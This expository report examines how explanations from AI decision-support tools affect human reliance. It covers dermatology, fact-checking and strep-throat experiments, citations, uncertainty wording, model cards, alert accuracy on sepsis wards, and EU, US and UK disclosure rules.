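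Across all four displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which was not significant, so the AI mostly reduced false alarms and did not measurably help people find cancers. The gap in accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed from 3.3 to 1.7 points, but the statistical analysis does not rule out chance as the cause.

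The rationales had the largest effect in both directions, but neither effect on its own differed significantly from that of the plain prediction (p = 0.183 when the AI was right and p = 0.108 when it was wrong). The evidence is stronger when the two are combined. With rationales, the change in accuracy was 34.5 points better when the AI was right than when it was wrong, compared with 23.2 points for the plain prediction. The rationales therefore widened this gap by 11.3 points (confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6), which suggests that they led people to follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

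Rationales improved overall accuracy more than the plain prediction did because the AI was right in five cases out of six. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and people react as they did here, accuracy changes by 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) points with rationales and by 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*) points with the plain prediction. The two are equal when *p* is about 58%. With an AI that is right half the time, rationales would lower accuracy by almost 4 points and the plain prediction would lower it by 3, though people might learn to follow such an AI less.

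Three dermatologists rated how well each explanation fitted the image and how much it supported a diagnosis. Even explanations they rated poorly could persuade lay people. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written rationales raised accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images and 11 points more than heat maps.

When the AI was wrong, highly rated rationales lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a recognized sign of melanoma but also occurs in harmless moles. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the rationales, which more often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. A check for invented facts would therefore have missed much of the problem.

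When wrong advice came with a rationale, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less closely. People who are confident in a wrong answer have less reason to seek a second opinion.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

In the second experiment, which was much harder, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, without any patient history, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases.

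| Display | Gain in accuracy of the first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 25.8 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points |
| Similar images | 21.0 points |
| Written rationale | 17.7 points |

The physicians gained least from the rationales, 8.1 points less than from the plain prediction, but this difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

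In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors and performed best with the prediction alone. The claim that they caught errors rests on how little physicians' accuracy changed when the AI was wrong, by 0 to 2.1 points across the displays, whereas lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 points. Clinicians' average performance was highest with the prediction alone, but this does not establish that they perform best that way.

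However, people can only lose accuracy on cases they would otherwise have got right. If the cases with wrong advice were of average difficulty, the physicians could lose at most 11.5 percentage points on them, compared with about 70 for the lay people. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, so they could lose 0.3 correct answers on average. About 19 physicians used each display after answering alone, so together they could lose five or six correct answers per display. Even if they had followed every wrong prediction, their accuracy would have changed little.

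Accuracy also can't show whether a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician first writes "ringworm", sees the AI's wrong prediction of Lyme disease, and changes the answer to match. That is over-reliance in the ordinary sense, but accuracy stays the same because both answers were wrong. To test whether physicians resist wrong advice, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis, or use cases that physicians usually diagnose correctly without AI.

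Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which makes this comparison fairer than the one with lay people. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians, a significant difference. People who knew more about skin disease were also less likely to be deferential.

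This measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI completely and got 11.5% of cases right would still have about a three-in-four chance of missing every case with wrong advice, and could then be classed as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had been less accurate without AI (65.8% compared with 72.5% among lay people), because people who do badly alone are more likely to be classed as deferential, however they use the advice.

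The rationales may have had one benefit for physicians. Among those who saw them, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (r = .49), while without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (r = .08). These correlations appear to compare physicians with each other, so they don't show that a physician could tell which of their own answers were right.

Explanations in words have worked better for specialists. In the eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and did slightly better when named features were also marked on the image. Still, only 34 of the 76 dermatologists did better with the explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Unlike the primary care physicians, these dermatologists were accurate enough to recognize a doubtful feature and had markings that showed them where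 to look.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, the other half of the participants saw the AI's advice with the photograph from the start. They answered, then reconsidered after the advice disappeared. Everyone therefore answered twice, and the researchers could compare final answers.

Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant. The comparison is imperfect because people who answered alone first could still see the AI's advice when they gave their final answer, while the others could not.

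More people were deferential when the AI came first. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points for lay people. Among physicians, it was largest with rationales, at 19 points, or 12 after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. None of these increases was statistically significant after adjustment. The preprint's summary nevertheless concludes that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI also quotes Xu as saying that rationales shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. The results suggest these effects but don't establish them.

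### Showing the evidence itself

The rationales in the dermatology study came without sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can read the evidence on the same screen. They gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

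One group saw only the verdict and percentage. A second group also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The groups did not differ significantly, so neither kind of explanation measurably changed over-reliance or correct use.

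The evidence got far more attention than links usually do. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. But explanations partly replaced reading. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them.

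Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to judge the AI successfully. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Participants were also paid to evaluate claims and had to report what information they used for each one, which probably encouraged them to read it. Choosing more research had no drawback for them, whereas a doctor who orders another test delays treatment and a caseworker who makes another call has less time for the next family.

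Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups, from −.17 to −.35. These results can hardly both be right, because the groups did not differ in trust or in how often they followed the AI. The three negative correlations average −.29, which is exactly the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may describe that relationship instead.

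### When a citation helps

A citation helps users catch a mistake only if the source exists, it bears on the claim, and somebody opens it.

A language model can produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, because the usual form of a reference is easy to predict. Software can catch many invented references by looking each one up in a database. Developers can also have the model write from documents the system has already retrieved, which makes invented references less likely.

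Whether a real source supports the claim is harder to check automatically. A guideline for adults may not apply to a child, and a paper may report that a drug lowered blood pressure without showing that it saved lives. A system that searches for sources after making a prediction may also find only those that support the prediction. The similar images in the dermatology study had this weakness, since all carried the predicted diagnosis. The paediatricians interviewed by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues also wanted to see evidence against a diagnosis, which a list of supporting papers would not give them.

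In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied people who answered questions with a language model's help. According to Warren and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, but they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time.

The sources must therefore have influenced many people who never read them. Warren and colleagues suggest this happened because the sources looked credible. The experimenters had checked that the sources were accurate, but in everyday use nobody has done that, and an irrelevant paper from a respected journal looks just as credible as a relevant one. When Warren and colleagues removed the source names from their own documents, some participants judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics, which misleading documents can also contain.

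Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 20 of 100 cases, and in 15 of those 20 the cited source doesn't support the advice. If users open the source a quarter of the time and then notice the problem in four out of five cases, they catch three of the 20 mistakes. If they always opened it, they would catch 12. They would still miss eight, including five where the source does support the advice, for example because the cited guideline is right but the patient's blood sample was mislabelled.

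The difference between 3 and 12 is a good reason to put the relevant passage next to the claim instead of behind a link. For the sepsis patient, the screen could show the guideline's sentence on lactate beside the laboratory result. Doctors interviewed by Mansi and colleagues wanted easy access to guidelines and research papers, and a short passage is much quicker to read than a whole paper. It can leave out important context, though, so users still need a way to open the full document.

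Users can spot some mistakes just by reading the rationale. Warren and colleagues report that earlier studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, suggest that inconsistencies in an AI's explanation can reduce over-reliance. A doctor who reads that a patient has "no sign of infection" and, two lines later, "a likely chest infection" can become suspicious without opening a source. One of the fact-checkers wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But a rationale can be consistent and still be wrong, like the one about the asymmetrical mole.

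### Uncertainty in words

Language models can also express doubt in a sentence, such as "I'm not sure, but this could be sepsis." Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which such phrases reduced over-reliance. Reducing over-reliance doesn't ensure correct use, because people may also start to reject good advice.

A phrase expressing doubt in an AI's answer can help users if they check the answer, but can lead to worse decisions if they simply reject it. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Such a phrase appears in 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones. A user who rejects every doubtful answer and chooses the opposite makes 72 correct decisions, compared with 80 for a user who always follows the AI. A user who investigates the 32 doubtful answers, settles each one correctly, and accepts the rest makes 92 correct decisions.

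An expression of doubt in a written rationale is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. A language model may write "I'm not sure" because developers asked for a cautious tone, or because similar texts contain the phrase. A hospital can check whether such phrases are informative by grouping past answers by their wording. If answers with "probably" were right 71% of the time and answers with "almost certainly" 73%, users would learn almost nothing from the wording. If the rates were 60% and 95%, the hospital could print them beside the phrases, since one doctor may read "probably" as 55% and another as 90%.

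The fact-checking experiment could not show this kind of benefit because it used eight claims balanced so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Favouring the high-certainty verdicts was sensible, but with these claims it couldn't help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Explaining why a system is uncertain can be harder than stating that it is. One claim the AI checked was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was invested in building it. The AI judged the claim false, with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated this figure from how evenly the model spread its probabilities, so it was not the chance that the verdict was right, but a reader could easily take it that way and conclude that the claim was probably true. The explanation attributed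 some of the uncertainty to a document whose wording agreed with the claim, but that document had repeated the claim in order to deny it.

The method behind this explanation first finds the passages that influenced the model's certainty, so it may have exposed a real weakness in how the model read the document. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. Another group saw reasons for the verdict, which summarized why the claim was false and were much easier to follow. An explanation that accurately describes a model's confused reasoning may look worse to users than a tidy argument, even when it gives them better reasons for doubt.

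## Accuracy, training data and limits of the system

System-level information is the same for every patient, unlike the lactate reading, the 18% risk and the reasons for it. It covers what the system is for, whose records it was trained on, how often it is right and where it tends to fail. Developers often put these facts in a short standard document called a model card.

Facts about a system that are the same for every patient help a doctor decide which alerts to doubt only if she compares them with the patient. For example, if the developers tested the system only on adults, she has a strong reason not to rely on an alert for a child, but this makes no difference to an alert for a 71-year-old.

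### Comparing the system with the case

| Fact | Invented entry for the sepsis system | What it could mean for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimates the risk of sepsis within six hours for adults on general wards | A low risk is no reason to send someone home for the night |
| Performance in similar cases | Catches 80% of sepsis cases overall, but 55% among patients on drugs that suppress the immune system | The lack of an alert is less reassuring for a transplant patient |
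| Training population | Admissions to one city hospital, with few patients under 30 | The estimate for a 19-year-old rests on little data |
| Date | Records from 2017 to 2021 | A treatment that became common in 2024 may have changed the risk |
| Known failures | Many false alerts in the first hours after surgery | An alert an hour after an operation is weaker evidence |
| Outside validation | Tested at two other city hospitals | Nobody knows how accurate it is at a small rural hospital |

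Users can easily take an output to mean more than the developers intended. In *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, Helenason, Ekström and colleagues (2024) studied Dermalyser, a prototype that checks magnified photographs of the skin for melanoma. It returns either "Melanoma cannot be excluded" or "No signs of Melanoma". Its developers trained it on 6,714 images of melanomas and non-malignant pigmented lesions, which did not include other skin cancers. A doctor who reads "No signs of Melanoma" as "not cancer" could send home a patient with a squamous cell carcinoma. One of the Swedish primary care doctors in the study wanted the system to cover that cancer too.

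A system's accuracy in similar cases can change what a user should do. Suppose a system is right in 800 of 1,000 yes/no cases: 630 of the 700 patients under 75, and 170 of the 300 older ones. A doctor working alone is right 70% of the time in both age groups. If she knows only the system's overall accuracy of 80%, her best choice is to follow it in every case, which gives 800 correct decisions. If she knows its accuracy for each age group, she can follow it for the younger patients and decide the older ones herself, which gives 630 + 210 = 840.

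Accuracy rates for patient groups need to be based on enough cases. If the system was right for 12 of 20 older patients, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. An 80-year-old woman with kidney disease who takes immune-suppressing drugs also belongs to at least four groups, each with its own rate, and the developers may have tested the system on only three patients who belong to all of them.

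Testing a system on a group of patients gives better evidence of how well it works for them than the makeup of its training data. A sepsis system trained on few young patients may still work well for them if sepsis looks much the same at every age, and one trained on many may still work badly. If the developers have tested a system on 2,000 patients under 30, the doctor can go by that result. The training data matter most when nobody has run such a test.

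Testing a system at the hospital that supplied its training data can make it look better than it is. If doctors there order a lactate test only when they are already worried, the model can learn to treat the existence of a result, whatever its value, as a warning sign. At a hospital that measures everyone's lactate, having a result no longer signals a doctor's concern, so the system performs worse. Testing at other hospitals can expose this kind of problem if their doctors differ in the relevant habits, such as when they order tests.

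### How many alerts are right

Developers usually describe an alert by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. The table applies the sepsis alert from the earlier base-rate example, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to 1,000 patients in each of three places.

| | Intensive care | General ward | Low-risk ward |
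|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) | 10 (1%) |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 32 | 8 |
| False alerts | 80 | 96 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Risk of sepsis without an alert | 5.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.0% | 89.6% | 89.9% |

A doctor can't judge from an accuracy of 90% how likely an alert is to be correct. The system's accuracy is highest on the low-risk ward, where its alerts are least reliable, because accuracy counts every healthy patient for whom the system raises no alert, and that ward has the most of them. A system that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate there but would miss every patient who was ill.

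If *s* is the sensitivity, *t* the specificity and *b* the base rate, the share of alerts that are right is

*sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)].

This is quicker to calculate by hand using odds. An alert goes off for 80% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who won't, so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight. On the general ward, the odds are 1 to 24 (4 to 96) before an alert and 8 to 24 after one, which is a 25% risk.

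The 25% is an average over all alerts, from those barely above the threshold to near-certain ones. A doctor who can see this patient's calibrated probability of 18% should use that figure instead.

The share of alerts that are correct can show that the displayed probabilities are inaccurate. The system alerts only when it estimates a risk of at least 15%, so if its probabilities were calibrated on the low-risk ward, at least 15% of the alerts there would be correct. Only 7.5% are, so the system must be overstating the risk on that ward.

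Sensitivity and specificity can change between places too. If sepsis on the low-risk ward is milder and harder to spot, the alert might catch only 60% of cases, and 6 of its 105 alerts would be right. Instead of relying on figures from elsewhere, a hospital can count its own alerts and tell doctors, for example, that 25 of the last 100 on their ward were right. These counts can understate the alert's accuracy, because a doctor who treats an infection promptly after an alert may prevent the sepsis, and the alert would then look false in the records.

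Dermalyser reached a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 65% in preliminary tests. If 20 of every 1,000 lesions that a primary care doctor checks are melanomas, the system would report "Melanoma cannot be excluded" for 18 melanomas and 343 harmless lesions, so 5% of those messages would concern a melanoma. It would report "No signs of Melanoma" for the other 639, two of which would be melanomas. The cautious wording of the first message suits a 5% risk much better than "melanoma detected" would. Lesions that receive the second message have a 0.3% risk of being melanoma, compared with 2% before the test, but one melanoma in ten would still receive that message.

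### Accuracy figures for strep throat

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared accuracy figures with two other kinds of explanation. The participants were 121 US clinicians who treat patients remotely: 48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners. For each of eight patients with a sore throat, they read a case description, looked at a smartphone photograph of the throat, and decided whether the patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection. They also chose whether to advise supportive care, prescribe antibiotics or send the patient for a test.

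For the first four patients, participants saw the Modified Centor score, an established rule that estimates the likelihood of strep from age, fever, cough, swollen neck glands and pus on the tonsils. For the other four they saw advice from a mock-up of an AI system, which simply said positive or negative. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three explanations of that advice:

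- accuracy figures for the AI, including its sensitivity and specificity, beside those of the rapid strep test
- feature contributions, as bars for redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue
- example cases, two with the same prediction as the patient and two with the opposite one

Each set of four patients included two with strep and two without.

| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with example cases |
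|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Share of advice followed | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Clinicians who saw accuracy figures followed the AI more than they had followed the Centor score, although they trusted the AI less. They also sent more patients without strep for a test. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of the other two AI groups, so the figures may not have lowered it. The researchers note that clinicians know the Centor score well and that prestigious medical organizations endorse it.

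Only two of the differences between the three explanations in the table were significant. Clinicians shown example cases had higher specificity and followed more of the advice than those shown feature contributions. Showing accuracy figures was not clearly better or worse than either alternative on any measure.

Much of the rise in sensitivity from 0.10 to about 0.6 may come from replacing a low probability with a plain label. For patients with strep, the Centor display showed a likelihood of 11–17%, while the AI display showed "positive". A clinician who concluded from the Centor display that the patient probably didn't have strep had understood it correctly, yet the researchers counted the answer as a missed case and as disagreement with the score. The researchers themselves mention this difference between the displays.

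The AI's advice was also right every time, so agreeing with it was the same as being accurate. The group with example cases shows this, since the average of 0.62 and 0.90 is 0.76, exactly the share of advice they followed. The findings that clinicians agreed with the AI more and were more accurate with it are therefore a single result. The experiment could measure only under-reliance. Clinicians with accuracy figures rejected 38% of the correct positive advice and 23% of the negative.

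No group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the accuracy figures had any effect beyond that of the word "positive". Every participant also used the Centor score first, on a different set of patients, so practice, tiredness or easier photographs could each account for part of the difference between the score and the AI.

Each participant saw only two patients with strep in each half of the experiment. The averages and their spread are consistent with roughly three-quarters of participants finding one of the two strep cases with the AI and the rest finding both. The researchers deliberately chose some misleading photographs, and one hard case could produce the same sensitivity in all three groups whatever explanation came with it. They also excluded participants who found no strep cases, which slightly favours the AI because most people had already missed both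 cases with the Centor score, but this can't have mattered much because they excluded at most five eligible people for any reason.

The researchers made up accuracy figures that looked clinically acceptable and showed the same ones to every participant in that group. A stronger experiment would show some clinicians the figures for a good system and others the figures for a poor one, with each system's advice wrong as often as its figures implied. If both groups followed the advice equally often, the figures would have made no difference to how much they relied on it. Adding a group that saw only the advice would test whether users needed the figures to adjust how much they relied on the advice.

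### Telling users where a system fails

A description of the kinds of cases a system handles badly gives users information that an overall accuracy figure doesn't. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. They found that the descriptions could improve people's accuracy by helping them recognize the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate.

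This is closer to correct use than a rise in overall agreement would be. But the tasks had little in common with deciding whether to treat a patient or remove a child from home, so it is uncertain how much professionals would benefit.

Such a warning works only if users can tell which cases it applies to. A doctor can see that a photograph is blurred or that a patient had surgery this morning. She probably can't see which model of scanner produced an image, so a warning about one model would leave her suspicious of all of them. The software often has that information and could show the warning only for images from that model.

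Users also need to know how much less accurate the system is where it is weak. "Less accurate for patients over 75" could mean that accuracy drops from 80% to 78%, which is no reason to use the system differently, or to 57%, which is a reason for a doctor who does better alone to rely on it less. A vague warning can do harm, as the initial notice in the house-price experiment seems to have done to less experienced people.

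Explanations can list only the failures that somebody has found. Nobody could have warned the Allegheny County hotline workers about the false zeros before somebody noticed them. If a model card lists three weaknesses, readers may even think there are no others.

Medical literature is another source of information about whether to believe a system. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied how clinicians check each other's suggestions and found that they often refer to published research. The researchers built a prototype that used the language model GPT-3 to find studies that supported an AI's suggestion or cast doubt on it, including doubt about whether it applied to the patient. Clinicians from three disease areas tried the prototype, and the researchers judged the approach promising. Such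 a study can show that a design fits the way clinicians work, but it doesn't measure whether they reject more wrong advice.

Research on a treatment does not show how accurate the system is. For example, a trial showing that a drug lowers blood pressure supports a recommendation to prescribe it, but does not show how often the system chooses the right patients. Helenason and colleagues interviewed 15 doctors, who mostly talked about evidence on the system itself. One said it would be easier to use the tool "if a good clinical study would confirm that it works in practice". Others wanted dermatologists to recommend it, or asked who would be responsible if it missed a melanoma.

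One doctor expected to find it hard to dismiss a suspicious-looking lesion, even if the phone classified it as benign. That caution is sensible when the system misses one melanoma in ten. A study showing high accuracy could make the doctor less cautious, which would be justified for lesions like those in the study but risky for others. The doctor would therefore need to know which lesions the study covered as well as its result.

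### What the rules require, and for whom

Laws and official guidance differ on who must receive information about a system. A duty to inform a hospital doesn't guarantee that its doctors learn anything, and a duty to inform patients may apply only after the doctor has decided.

| Rule | Who provides the information | Who receives it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The organization that uses it | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
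| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider, through the design | The people who oversee the system | Postponed, as above |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organization that uses it | Among others, the affected persons | Postponed, as above |
| US FDA guidance on decision support | Developers who want to avoid regulation as a medical device | Health professionals | Current, not binding |
| US "source attributes" | Developers of certified health-record software | Clinicians and other users | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
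| UK guidance on explanations | The organization that uses AI | Mainly affected persons, also staff and auditors | Current, not binding |

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", which develops a system, and the "deployer", which uses it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a tool that predicts how much longer patients will stay in intensive care. When the unit is full, a coordinator uses the predictions to help choose whom to move. The software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the coordinator is the user, a role for which the Act has no separate category.

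Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. That covers much of what a doctor would need to compare the system with a patient. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output and override it, and it also refers to automation bias.

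Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. The hospital must also tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. These last two requirements might help a patient or applicant challenge a decision, but they don't help the user make it.

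Hummel and colleagues point out that the Act contains little about what users need and sets no user-centred technical requirements. A hospital could have complete instructions while its coordinator sees only the output "four more days". Whether that would satisfy Article 14 may depend on standards that European bodies are still developing.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

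The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The law excludes software that meets several conditions, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the intended use, the patients, the inputs, the logic of the algorithm and the evidence that it works.

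This gives developers a reason to inform users only if they want to stay outside device regulation. A sepsis alert would have trouble qualifying, because a doctor facing an emergency has little time to review anything.

In the US, a more direct duty to users of health-record software is about to end. Hospitals in certain Medicare programmes have to use certified health-record software. Since January 2025, developers who supply predictive tools with that software have had to make 31 "source attributes" available. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and training data, and how the developers validated it and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen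 or through a link.

The agency responsible is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that the rule also ends the certification requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

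ONC's main reason for the change is that developers had reported that most clinicians didn't engage with the information. Developers save money from the change, so they aren't neutral, but their claim fits the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, in which most clinicians didn't know that their sepsis system displayed factors.

Few doctors read this information at the bedside, but that is weak evidence that it is useless. A doctor has no reason to reread the description of the training population at every alert. Nonalgorithmic argues that the main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who could use the attributes to reject a tool or to check a developer's promises later. A safety team that learned of frequent false alerts after surgery could switch the alert off for those patients, and the doctor would benefit without reading the model card.

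The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, a hospital that wants the information can ask for it in its purchase contract, though small clinics have less bargaining power than large hospital groups.

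The source of a tool's funding can matter to a single decision. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payments biased the system, which may have been designed to leave unclear requests to people. But a reviewer who knows how the vendor is paid and how often clinicians approved requests the AI had not has good reason to read a refusal closely.

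**The UK.** The Information Commissioner's Office regulates data protection. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sets out six types of explanation for decisions made with AI:

- **Rationale:** why the system reached this result
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages it, and whom to ask for a human review
- **Data:** which data went into this decision, and which data trained the model
- **Fairness:** what the organization did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
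- **Safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is
- **Impact:** what the decision could mean for the person and for society

The guidance mainly concerns the people affected by decisions. It describes an explanation's primary aim as justifying a result to the individual whose interests are at stake, and several of the six types of explanation are meant to reassure people or let them challenge a decision. An accurate account of a poor system should instead cause concern. The guidance treats staff chiefly as people who pass explanations on, although it also recommends training them to understand error rates and to avoid relying on the system too much or too little.

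The ICO recommends showing test results in the interface, including results from outside validation, with help on what the measures mean and how uncertain they are. Users need this help because the measures are easy to confuse. The guidance itself contains a mistaken example, "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives". Precision is the share of alerts that are right, so raising it reduces false alarms. The usual way to raise it is to alert less often, which makes a system miss more of the patients who need help.

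## How much to show, and when

A doctor who has one minute for a sepsis alert can't read every kind of information described so far, even though each might be useful. Suppose the screen shows seven items, each takes 15 seconds to read and check, and only one would reveal that the lactate result came from another patient's blood. The doctor has time for four items, so if she picks them at random, she has a 57% chance of finding the mistake. If the screen showed only that item and two others, she would have time for all three and would find it every time. An item that works well when researchers test it alone can therefore fail on a full screen, because the doctor may not get to it.

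Items that nobody reads can still influence a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without judging its content.

Several items can also agree because they share a mistake. If a mislabelled blood sample gives a falsely high lactate, the system will retrieve earlier patients with a high lactate, attribute eight points of risk to the lactate, and produce a paragraph about poor oxygen supply. A doctor may count these as three reasons to believe the alert, although all three depend on the same sample.

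### Showing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that detail can hinder users. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up weighted inputs. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and the same predicted price.

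The researchers varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants could see the model's weights. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights, even though they reported slightly more confidence in its predictions. The second experiment found no such difference in confidence. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than they were.

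The researchers then tested whether participants noticed large mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who had seen a prediction priced the three-bathroom apartment higher than people working without a model did, and those who could see the model's weights stayed closest to its excessive price.

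| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of visible weights on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they learned about the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected the model less without the warning, with no significant difference when they saw it |

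That apartment was invented, so it had no true price. But the first two experiments also included a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People who saw the weights priced it less accurately than people who saw only the prediction, and both groups did worse than people without a model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights distracted participants from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, since a sentence pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight inputs and their weights also priced ordinary apartments least accurately, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the data.

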